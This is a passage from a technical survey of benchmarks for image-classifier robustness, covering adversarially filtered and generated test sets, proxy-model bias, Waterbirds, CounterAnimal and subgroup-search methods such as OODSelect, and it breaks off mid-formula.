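The search for dragonflies started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. The students chose 80 of those, though they could have found hundreds more with more time. The finished set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could classify about 90% of them correctly.

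Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. DeiT-base, a newer kind of network called a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, raised its accuracy to 11.41%.

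Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it still scored below 2%. The training portion was only about 6,000 images, but the result suggests that the set contains many different problems rather than one that a little training could fix. Among the candidates, the researchers saw networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. In a series of pictures of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from frame to frame and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These examples suggest shortcuts, but the filter selects only for errors, so it doesn't show what caused them. To show that the background is responsible, researchers have to vary it deliberately, as CounterAnimal does.

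Scores on ImageNet-A have since risen, and ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model from 2021, gets 71.28% of the images right without any training on the set. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, still use ImageNet-A in their audit of CLIP, BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2, and report that "robust" versions of CLIP can be more vulnerable to naturally hard images. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar effect on a small scale, when a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny optimised alterations scored 1.68%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50.

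### Zooming in

Some of the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from how the pictures are framed. Preparing an image for a classifier usually means shrinking it until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cutting out a central square of 224. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that the useful part of an ImageNet-A picture tends to be in the middle, with more distracting objects around it than in ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they enlarged each picture before cutting out the centre, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. The original filter had tried ten crops of each picture, but these differed in position, not scale.

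They also tried cropping each image at many combinations of scale and position, and counted an image as solved if the network got at least one crop right. With the 36 most useful combinations, ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of ImageNet-A and the large CLIP model 97.16%. These figures overstate the networks' accuracy, because picking the right crop requires already knowing the answer, and 36 different random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one 18% of the time. Still, ResNet-50 scored far above 18%, so it can recognise many of these objects when given a suitable crop.

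A better score on ImageNet-A may therefore mean that a model is better at finding the object, rather than at recognising it in an unusual form. The original failures still matter to anyone who gives the classifier the whole picture. Enlarging the centre of the image improved all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which seems to need some background.

### Generated images

The web has a limited supply of photographs, especially of rare combinations such as a bench in a swimming pool, but an image generator can keep producing more. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) tried an early version of this idea in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, working mostly with very small images such as handwritten digits. They trained a network to turn a label and a short list of numbers into a picture, then searched for lists whose pictures made the classifier uncertain.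 Because extreme numbers tend to produce unrealistic pictures, the search also rewarded lists close to the centre of the range seen in training.

By 2022, generators could follow a written description, and errors could be described in words too. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used this to look for mistakes by a ResNet-50. They asked the generator Imagen for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", classified the results, and kept the serious errors, where none of the network's top three guesses was even in the same broader category as the right answer. They grouped similar errors, and a captioning model called Flamingo described each group. The description z then went back to the generator as a prompt, to see whether it made errors on the label y more likely than the plain prompt did:

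$$\Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid z, y] > \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid y]$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for a generated image x. If the description passed, they tried its sentences one at a time to find a shorter description that still worked. The table shows how often the network made a particular mistake with and without the added words.

| Mistake | Added words | Plain prompt | With added words |
|---|---|---|---|
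| Persian cat called a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 1 in 455,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Fly called a bee | "it is on a flower" | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Crayfish called a chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 1 in 215,000 | 1 in 60 |

Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 examples of each mistake, which took 9.1 million images for the first entry in the table. Because each rate is based on only 20 errors, the ratios could be wrong by nearly a factor of two, but this is small compared with an increase of several hundredfold. Finding a serious error of any kind took fewer images, between about 110 and 900 with the plain prompts.

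Real photographs would have exposed errors much faster. The same network misclassified 16% of ImageNet's own test pictures of Persian cats, 8% of those of flies and 18% of those of crayfish, compared with less than 1% of the images generated from plain prompts. The generator evidently produces typical, easy examples. It is useful because a tester can describe a suspected weakness in a prompt and generate thousands more pictures that fit it.

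It is less clear how well the descriptions apply to real pictures. In photographs from Google's image search, the network mistook two of 30 flies on flowers for bees, compared with none of 30 plain flies. For crayfish in nets, the corresponding counts were four and none. Wiles and colleagues then tested 36 more descriptions by downloading 100 pictures for each prompt and running five ResNet-50s on them. Six of the descriptions raised the rate of the expected mistake. For example, the networks called 10.3% of flying robins hummingbirds, up from 1.1% of robins in general.

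For the other 30 descriptions, the expected mistake never occurred, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few pictures, which is plausible for rare mistakes. That explanation can't account for all 30, because one was a white envelope with a red dot, which the ResNet-50 had called a ping-pong ball in 75% of generated images. Either the search engine returned few such envelopes, or the generated envelopes looked different from real ones.

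Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, combined generation with adversarial filtering. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object in every combination with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The odd combinations alone did not make the images hard, since CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 94% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that all four of their proxy models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) misclassified. After people checked these, 4,835 were left.

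On these images, ResNet-101 scored 12.6% and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9%, though each scores about 68% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA, which scored 49.7%, and MiniGPT-4, which scored 72.0%. These models chose between only two answers, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP had rated most likely, so their scores are not comparable with the first two, and LLaVA did no better than guessing.

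Training on generated images mostly improved accuracy on other generated images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small model, on ImageNet together with generated images that the proxies had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. Extra training on ImageNet alone raised it to 24.8%, so the generated images added only 1.3 percentage points.

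### Why the proxy always looks bad

Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 200 of 1,000 images, and that 120 of these errors are the same. Both are 80% accurate, and neither is better than the other. Their scores on filtered versions of the test depend on whose errors the tester keeps:

| Images kept | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| A's 200 errors | 0% | 40% |
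| B's 200 errors | 40% | 0% |
| The 280 that either gets wrong | 29% | 29% |
| The 120 that both get wrong | 0% | 0% |

Whichever of A and B is the proxy seems far less robust than the other. Using a third model, C, as the proxy still skews the comparison if C resembles one of them more than the other. Suppose C also gets 200 images wrong, and that A gets 150 of these wrong and B only 100. A then scores 25% and B 50% on those images, even though their overall accuracy is the same.

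This happens in practice on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 scores well under 1% and the much older AlexNet scores 1.75%, although ResNet-50 is far more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The effect is larger on ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues built from seven existing datasets by keeping images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified at all 324 zoom settings. That CLIP model scores 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, AlexNet scores 7.34%, and an OpenCLIP model with the same design but different training data scores 15.60%. AlexNet's higher scores do not show that it is the more robust classifier, so any comparison should leave out the proxy's score. The scores of the proxy's close relatives are also suspect.

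Wiles and colleagues measured how much of a filtered set is specific to one proxy. They used 12,332 generated images that fooled a ResNet-50 and 9,536 that fooled a vision transformer. They trained a second copy of each network in the same way from a different random starting point. The copies got 78% and 77% of the images wrong, so more than a fifth of the original errors were specific to a single training run. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K got between 39% and 61% of the images wrong, far more than chance overlap would produce.

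Requiring several proxies to fail makes the errors less specific to any one model. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of proxies from one to eight, the accuracy of models outside the group kept falling, though more slowly after four. Low scores on the resulting test are still weak evidence about unfamiliar images, because filtering alone can make a test this hard, even without strange backgrounds or materials. Zhang and colleagues also applied their filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on the ones it kept, about half its score on ImageNet-D. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also did worse on the filtered photographs.

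### Wrong labels and unrealistic pictures

Filtering also collects images whose labels are wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidate images are mislabelled, and that the proxy classifies 95% of the others correctly. The filter will keep about 100 mislabelled images, since the proxy's answer won't match the label, and 495 real errors, so 17% of the test is mislabelled. With a proxy that is 99% accurate, there are only 99 real errors, and half of the test is mislabelled. As classifiers improve, the people checking the images have to remove a larger share of them.

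Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from 13,925 images that had passed the filter. They first removed 295 that made no sense, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 more as doubtful, and a panel of students rejected 2,280 of them. The team also dropped 370 images in classes that are nearly synonymous, such as "tub" and "bathtub". That left 10,980 images, and they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong.

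A generated image is labeled with the object the tester asked for, but the generator doesn't always draw that object. Wiles and colleagues found the wrong object in 1.45% of images from unambiguous prompts. That is higher than their classifier's rate of serious errors on flies or crayfish, so even a fairly reliable generator could account for many of the apparent errors in a search. Longer prompts are riskier. When they asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, the generator drew a lemon and no saltshaker.

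Searching for images that make a classifier uncertain creates a related problem. Byun and colleagues point out that their generator can draw images that look partly like a 4 and partly like a 9. A classifier should be uncertain about those images, and a mismatch with the label the generator started from is weak evidence that the classifier's answer is wrong.

Correctly labeled pictures can also misrepresent what a classifier will encounter in use. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but they found blue crayfish in nine of 100 generated pictures. A classifier that failed on blue crayfish would score much worse on these pictures than on crayfish in the wild.

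### Sorting by agreement between models

OODBench, the 2026 test of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, also relies on proxies, but uses them to sort images by difficulty. Lin and colleagues started with photographs from four public datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of street scenes filmed from cars, in which people had already marked the objects. CLIP and BLIP-2 each scored how well every pair of an image and an object matched. A model flagged a pair if the score was below 0.05 or if some other category scored higher. Pairs that only one model flagged became the "simple" group, and pairs that both flagged became the "hard" one. The final benchmark has about 22,000 simple questions and 18,000 hard ones.

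Because only one category can have the highest score, the second condition makes the rule as written flag at least two of the three objects in a street scene with a bus, a bicycle and a traffic light, however familiar the scene is. Lin and colleagues intend this to some extent, since their definition of out-of-distribution includes objects that are not central to the picture. This effect also helps explain why so many of the hard pairs involve incidental objects in ordinary photographs.

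Lin and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the choice of proxies by sorting one of the datasets again with two other models, GroupViT and LiT, replacing first only CLIP and then both original proxies. The accuracy of the four models they tested changed by no more than 2.2 points. The choice among these proxies therefore seems to matter little, although all four proxies learned to match images with text and may all tend to overlook small objects.

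The number of proxies mattered more. Test accuracy was highest on images selected by one proxy and fell with two, but rose again with three for most of the tested models. Lin and colleagues chose two proxies, arguing that the resulting images come closest to what is unfamiliar to large models. The argument is circular, because their evidence is that the models did worst on those images, and the benchmark is supposed to measure how badly models do on unfamiliar images.

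### From failures to failure rates

One checked photograph that a classifier gets wrong proves that it can fail, and a few hundred similar ones prove that the failure is not a fluke. ImageNet-A showed in 2019 that networks with excellent test scores failed on thousands of clear, unaltered photographs, but it doesn't measure how often such photographs occur. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed the ResNet-50 filter. That is not the network's error rate, because the filter discarded errors where the network classified one of the ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, and it kept pictures in which the dragonfly couldn't be seen or the user had given the wrong name.

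A tester who wants a rate has to keep track of the discarded images as well. If the filter keeps a share p of the pool, a model's accuracy on the whole pool is

$$\text{acc} = p \cdot \text{acc}_{kept} + (1-p)\cdot \text{acc}_{discarded}$$

In the example with models A and B, A's errors are 20% of the pool. B scores 40% on them and 90% on the images that A got right, so B's true accuracy on the pool is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. Testing B on a random sample of the discarded images would be enough to estimate the second term. Even then, the rate applies only to that pool, and generated pictures differ systematically from other images.

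Failing to find an error is also weak evidence that none exists. Wiles and colleagues' method finds errors but, they write, it "cannot prove their absence". For example, their automatic search found that a green background made the network more likely to call a Persian cat a snow leopard, but it missed a more obvious and more damaging description, a cat walking in the snow. When they tried that description themselves, the mistake was five times as common as with the green background, and serious errors of all kinds rose to 8.15%.

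Rendering scenes from 3D models offers more control. For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) placed 3D objects in scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and varied the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. Each image's label is certain, and two images can differ in a single respect, which is hard to arrange with photographs or written prompts. The images aren't selected using a proxy, so no model starts at a disadvantage.

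The rendered sets were about as hard as ObjectNet on average. ResNet-50 did very badly on them, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much better. All the models did worse on objects seen from directly above. Fine-tuning on class labels often made a network more dependent on the background. Models that did well on the rendered images also tended to do well on established OOD tests.

Computer graphics are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so the drop in accuracy from photographs to rendered images combines the effect of the graphics with that of the viewpoint or fog. Comparing rendered views from above and from the front avoids most of this problem, since both are rendered in the same way. The average over all the rendered images is still not a real-world error rate, because some of the views are rare in real photographs, such as a microphone seen from directly above. But someone who knows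 how often a warehouse camera points straight down can weight the top-down result accordingly, which isn't possible with a set that contains only errors.

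## Tests that reverse a suspected shortcut

Adversarial filtering finds errors without showing what caused them. A tester who suspects a particular cue can change it, keep the object the same, and compare the accuracies. If a classifier recognises cows on grass and the same cows on sand equally well, it doesn't depend on the grass. Reversing the cue is usually a clearer test than removing it. A classifier that relies on the background may still identify a cow correctly on plain grey, but sand makes it more likely to answer "camel".

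### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird, such as a woodpecker. About 95% of the birds in the training set are on the matching background, but in the test set only half of the birds of each kind are, so the background no longer predicts the answer.

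| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of an imaginary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 78% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 95% |

If the groups turned up as often as they do in the training set, this classifier would be 97% accurate. On the test images it is 86% accurate. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group g, is 60%:

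$$\text{WGA}(h) = \min_{g}\ \Pr[h(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g]$$

Worst-group accuracy is now the usual score for tests of this kind, but it doesn't by itself show that a classifier relies on the background. A classifier that got 60% of waterbirds right on both backgrounds would have the same score, but its problem would be recognizing waterbirds in general. The evidence of a shortcut is the 35-point difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Calculating either number requires knowing the background of every test image, which is easy when the tester pasted it in and laborious otherwise.

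### When a shift can expose a shortcut

Many robustness tests change the background, hospital or camera without deliberately reversing a suspected shortcut, so they may not penalise classifiers that use it. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a classifier that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier used the tube as a cue. Testing it at a second hospital might not expose this if most patients with a collapsed lung there also have a tube, because looking for the tube would still raise accuracy.

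Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, set out what a test needs in order to detect such a cue. Let $f_{all}$ be a classifier that uses every cue that helps in training, and $f_{core}$ one that uses only the cues that stay valid, such as the lung itself. Using the extra cues helps in training, so $f_{all}$ has the higher ID accuracy. The test can reveal the shortcut only if using it costs accuracy on the new data:

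$$\text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{all}) < \text{acc}_{OOD}(f_{core})$$

They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for shortcuts but does not meet this kind of condition. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes two ways to meet it. The link between cue and label can reverse, or the cue's signal-to-noise ratio (how much it differs between classes relative to how much it varies within them) can fall far enough.

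How far is far enough? Take cows and camels again, with y = 1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel. Suppose the classifier extracts two numbers from each photograph, one from the animal's shape and one from the background:

$$c = y + \text{noise}, \qquad b = m\,y + \text{noise}$$

Both noises are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and m is the strength of the link between background and animal. In training, m = 1. The classifier answers "cow" when c + wb is positive, where w is the weight it gives to the background. Its accuracy is then

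$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+wm}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the bell-curve function behind the probit scale. The best weight in training is w = 1. The table compares that classifier with one that ignores the background and one in between.

| Weight on background | Training conditions (m = 1) | Link weakened (m = 0.6) | Link gone (m = 0) | Link reversed (m = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
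| None (w = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 91.0% | 87.8% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Full (w = 1) | 92.1% | 87.1% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

The test with the weakened link fails the condition. The classifier with full weight on the background loses five points but still beats the one that ignores the background, so a developer who had removed the shortcut would get a worse score. The test meets the condition when the link is gone or reversed, because the classifier that ignores the background then comes first. For w = 1, the crossover is at m = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the background has to lose almost 60% of its strength before full reliance on it scores worse than ignoring it. Ignoring the background also scores better if the link keeps its strength but the noise in the background grows by a factor of more than about 1.7.

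In the last two columns, the classifiers with higher accuracy in training conditions have lower accuracy on the test. This is the reverse of accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They then examined datasets from *WILDS* and from DomainBed, another widely used collection for domain generalisation, and found that most of the popular benchmarks do show one. They recommend giving priority to the benchmarks that don't. (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, later looked for suitable subsets inside the others.)

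This would help to explain why, on these benchmarks, ordinary training often matches or beats the many training methods designed to remove shortcuts. If the benchmarks don't penalise shortcuts, that result is weak evidence about whether the methods work.

The correlation is only an indirect sign and can mislead in both directions. In the example, all three classifiers get an equally strong signal from the animal's shape. Suppose a fourth gives full weight to the background but gets twice as strong a signal from the shape. It would score 98.3% in training conditions and 85.6% with the link reversed, compared with 92.1% and 63.8% for the third classifier. A collection of models that differed mainly in the strength of their shape signal would show accuracy on the line, even though reversing the background lowered every model's accuracy. The pattern can also break down without any shortcut, as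 it did when Miller and colleagues added random noise to small images. Where the cue is labelled, comparing the groups directly is safer.

### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds is limited as a test of large models because its pictures are collages and a classifier learns the shortcut from a training set designed to teach it. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) wanted to use real photographs to find shortcuts that CLIP had already learned from the web. They argued that the usual tests could not find these shortcuts because researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

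The CounterAnimal test uses animal names from ImageNet's list. For each name, the latest 300 to 800 photographs were downloaded from iNaturalist. Pictures were removed if they had wrong labels, damage or several kinds of object, or if the animal was small or largely hidden. The backgrounds of the remaining pictures were then labelled by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and "human".

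The last step used a proxy model, a CLIP network called ViT-B/32 that had trained on LAION-400M. It classified every photograph by choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if the proxy's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background on which it did best became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group. The finished set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Some of the proxy's results:

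| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Other models lost accuracy on the hard photographs too. In the next table, the LAION sets are web collections with relatively light filtering. DFN-2B and DataComp-1B are sets of image-caption pairs with much stricter filtering. The first seven models are versions of CLIP, and the last two are ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet.

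| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (much larger) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
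| ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training ViT-L/14 on five times as much LAION data reduced its drop by only 1.6 points. Even that may overstate the benefit of more data, because the proxy was trained on LAION-400M, which puts other models trained on that dataset at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M out of their own comparison for this reason. Their explanation is that a larger web collection can contain the same biases as a smaller one. For example, if most captioned photographs of polar bears show snow, collecting five times as many will not change the proportion.

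Filtering and model size seem to matter far more. Training on the strictly filtered 2 billion pairs gave a drop almost six points smaller than training on the unfiltered 2 billion, and with the LAION-2B data, the largest network had about half the drop of ViT-B/16. The drop did not shrink with every increase in size, though. It was 13.5 points for the second-largest network, ViT-G/14, and 12.6 for the smaller ViT-H/14.

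However, a better classifier can have a smaller drop in points just because its accuracy is closer to 100%. On the probit scale, moving from the unfiltered to the filtered 2 billion pairs reduces the drop only from 0.50 to 0.47, and moving from ViT-B/16 to the largest network reduces it from 0.54 to 0.42. By this measure, DFN's filtering mostly helps the model recognise animals better on any background, while more of the benefit of size remains. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in an analysis of effective robustness.

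The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models doesn't depend on the scale. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet both score 85.0% on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model scores 4.4 points higher on the hard ones. CLIP models are far ahead on sketches and paintings, so which kind of model looks more robust can depend on the test.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether training on captions protects a model from shortcuts. They analysed a simplified version of CLIP in which each image has one reliable feature and one background feature. They proved that if the background is prominent enough and matches the caption almost every time in training, the model will make many errors when that match no longer holds.

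To test this, they built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes in which 80% of each class's training images share one background colour. They fine-tuned CLIP with captions that named only the object or also named the background colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust to new colours than ordinary fine-tuning with class labels, even though the second kind gives the model a separate word for the background.

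### What else differs between the easy and hard photographs

CounterAnimal used the errors of a CLIP model, its proxy, to decide which backgrounds counted as hard. This favours the finding that CLIP models lose more accuracy than ImageNet models. The proxy has the largest drop, 30.2 points. The same network drops by about 24 points when trained on LAION-2B or OpenAI's collection instead, so roughly six points of the proxy's drop may be specific to it or its training data. Wang and colleagues chose a CLIP proxy to expose CLIP's shortcuts, and they report that the procedure also works for other models. The set is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share some shortcuts, but it can't show that they rely on shortcuts more than ImageNet models do in general.

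Chance also affected which animals qualified. An average group has between 130 and 160 photographs, and two groups of that size can easily differ by five points by chance, particularly when a rule picks the best and worst of several backgrounds. Chance can't explain an average drop of 30 points, but some of the 45 animals may have qualified without a real shortcut.

A more serious objection is that the object's appearance changes along with the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread and nothing in front of it, while one in a tree may be hunched behind branches. A dung beetle on someone's hand is in a different pose and light from one on the ground. Every ImageNet model in the paper also did worse on the hard photographs, by 8 to 20 points. These models may have learned some of the same shortcuts, or the photographs may be hard for other reasons.

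Removing the background is one way to separate the two. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model, which outlines each object in a picture, to cut out each object separately. They replaced everything around the object with grey, enlarged the result and gave it to an ordinary classifier. Accuracy rose on all five datasets they tried, including CounterAnimal, and came close to 100% on Waterbirds. The surroundings therefore seem to cause some of the errors, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show how much of CounterAnimal's gap they explain.

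The cut-outs are also an imperfect control. Enlarging the object can help by itself, as it did on ImageNet-A, and grey surroundings are unusual too. The method also has to choose the cut-out that shows the labelled object. In one version, Rubinstein and colleagues picked the cut-out for which the classifier gave the correct label the highest probability. This was meant to measure how much good cut-outs could help, but it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct label.

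An object's size and position can also affect how much the background matters. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a synthetic test set from 2025, varies the object's size and position as well as the background. Most models tested on it relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. CounterAnimal leaves out photographs in which the animal is small, so it may understate the problem for uses such as wildlife cameras, where animals often fill only a corner of the picture.

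### Tests that disagree about the best method

Developers use tests like Waterbirds to choose between training methods as well as between models. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the choice of test can change which method looks best. The method with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, a set of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two tests were negatively correlated. Both tests were hard enough to separate the methods, so the disagreement did not arise simply because one was too easy.

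Bell and colleagues then evaluated 22 methods themselves and proposed three requirements for a valid test:

- A network with ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The test should agree with other tests in which shortcuts cause a similar amount of difficulty, and agree less with tests in which they don't.

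ImageNetBG, a test of backgrounds in ImageNet pictures, failed all three. An ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across ImageNetBG's groups, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds, so no group did much worse than the others.

The third requirement needs a measure of how much difficulty a shortcut causes. It isn't enough to count how often the cue and the label occur together, because a network may be unable to use the cue. A network that receives only black-and-white images can't exploit colour, however well colour predicts the label. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with extra weight on images from small groups, which discourages the shortcut. They compare how probable the two networks make the correct labels Y for the images X in the worst test group:

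$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ordinary network})}$$

K is large when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. K is 1.32 for the standard version of Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The negative value means that reweighting made the correct labels in NICO++'s worst group less probable. The difficulty of NICO++ evidently comes mostly from something other than a shortcut, so its disagreement with Waterbirds is less surprising.

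They recommend that developers compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the test whose K is closest to theirs. The evidence for this advice is mixed. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets on which they could try all three ways of choosing a method.

| How the developer chooses a method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average over all tests | 71.5% |
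| Best average over valid tests only | 72.3% |
| Best on the valid test with the closest K | 71.8% |

The closest test gave the best choice on five of the eight datasets, but mostly by small margins, and on one dataset its choice scored almost eight points lower than the one made by averaging over the valid tests. That average always selected ReSample, which shows the network images from small groups more often. Dropping invalid tests looks worthwhile, but matching K needs more evidence. ReSample requires group labels for the training images, so it can only address a shortcut that the developer has already identified.

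### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Wang and colleagues also ran CounterAnimal on two early multimodal models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which chose among 20 easily confused names for each animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models in the study, but they aren't evidence of greater robustness, because the choice of names was different and accuracy was low even on the easy photographs.

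A tester can't list the likely shortcuts in advance for multimodal models as easily as for birds on land and water, because a question can be about anything in a picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes SpuriVerse, a benchmark built from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Its designers looked for cues that might have misled the model, then used generated images to check whether each cue really caused errors. This produced 124 kinds of shortcut, each with one real image and ten generated ones.

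The best of the 15 models tested answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. That score is a poor guide to current models, because choosing the questions by GPT-4o's errors almost guaranteed low scores and the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. A more informative result is that a model fine-tuned on generated images for some of the shortcuts reached 78.4% on shortcuts not in its training set. On Waterbirds, a developer has to know about the misleading background to correct for it, but here training on many different misleading cues also helped with new ones.

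## Finding failing subgroups inside a larger test set

A tester can reverse a shortcut only after suspecting it. Often nobody does, and the images that would expose it are already in the test set, outnumbered by images on which the shortcut does no harm. Take a test set of 1,000 images in which the background misleads classifiers on 200. The figures for these three classifiers are invented:

| Classifier | 800 ordinary images | 200 misleading images | All 1,000 |
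|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Middling | 80% | 42% | 72% |
| Strong | 90% | 35% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises by 13 points from the weakest classifier to the strongest, while accuracy on the 200 misleading images falls by 15 points. Checking those images separately would reveal the problem, but most test sets have no labels that identify such images. Researchers therefore look for failing groups using patterns in the models' errors or features that the misclassified images share.

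### OODSelect

Salaudeen and colleagues had argued that most popular benchmarks cannot expose shortcuts, and went on to search those benchmarks for images that can. Their method, OODSelect, ignores what the images show and uses only a record of which models got which images right:

1. Train many models on the same data. For each image dataset they trained between 944 and 4,200, from the old AlexNet to vision transformers.
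2. Measure each model's accuracy on new ID images.
3. Run every model on every OOD image and fill in a table Z, in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Fix a number S, and search for the S images on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible.
5. Compute the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Let $s_j$ be 1 if the search keeps image j and 0 if it drops it. Model i's accuracy on the kept images is then

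$$a_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If b is the list of the models' ID accuracies and a(s) the list of their accuracies on the kept images, the search looks for

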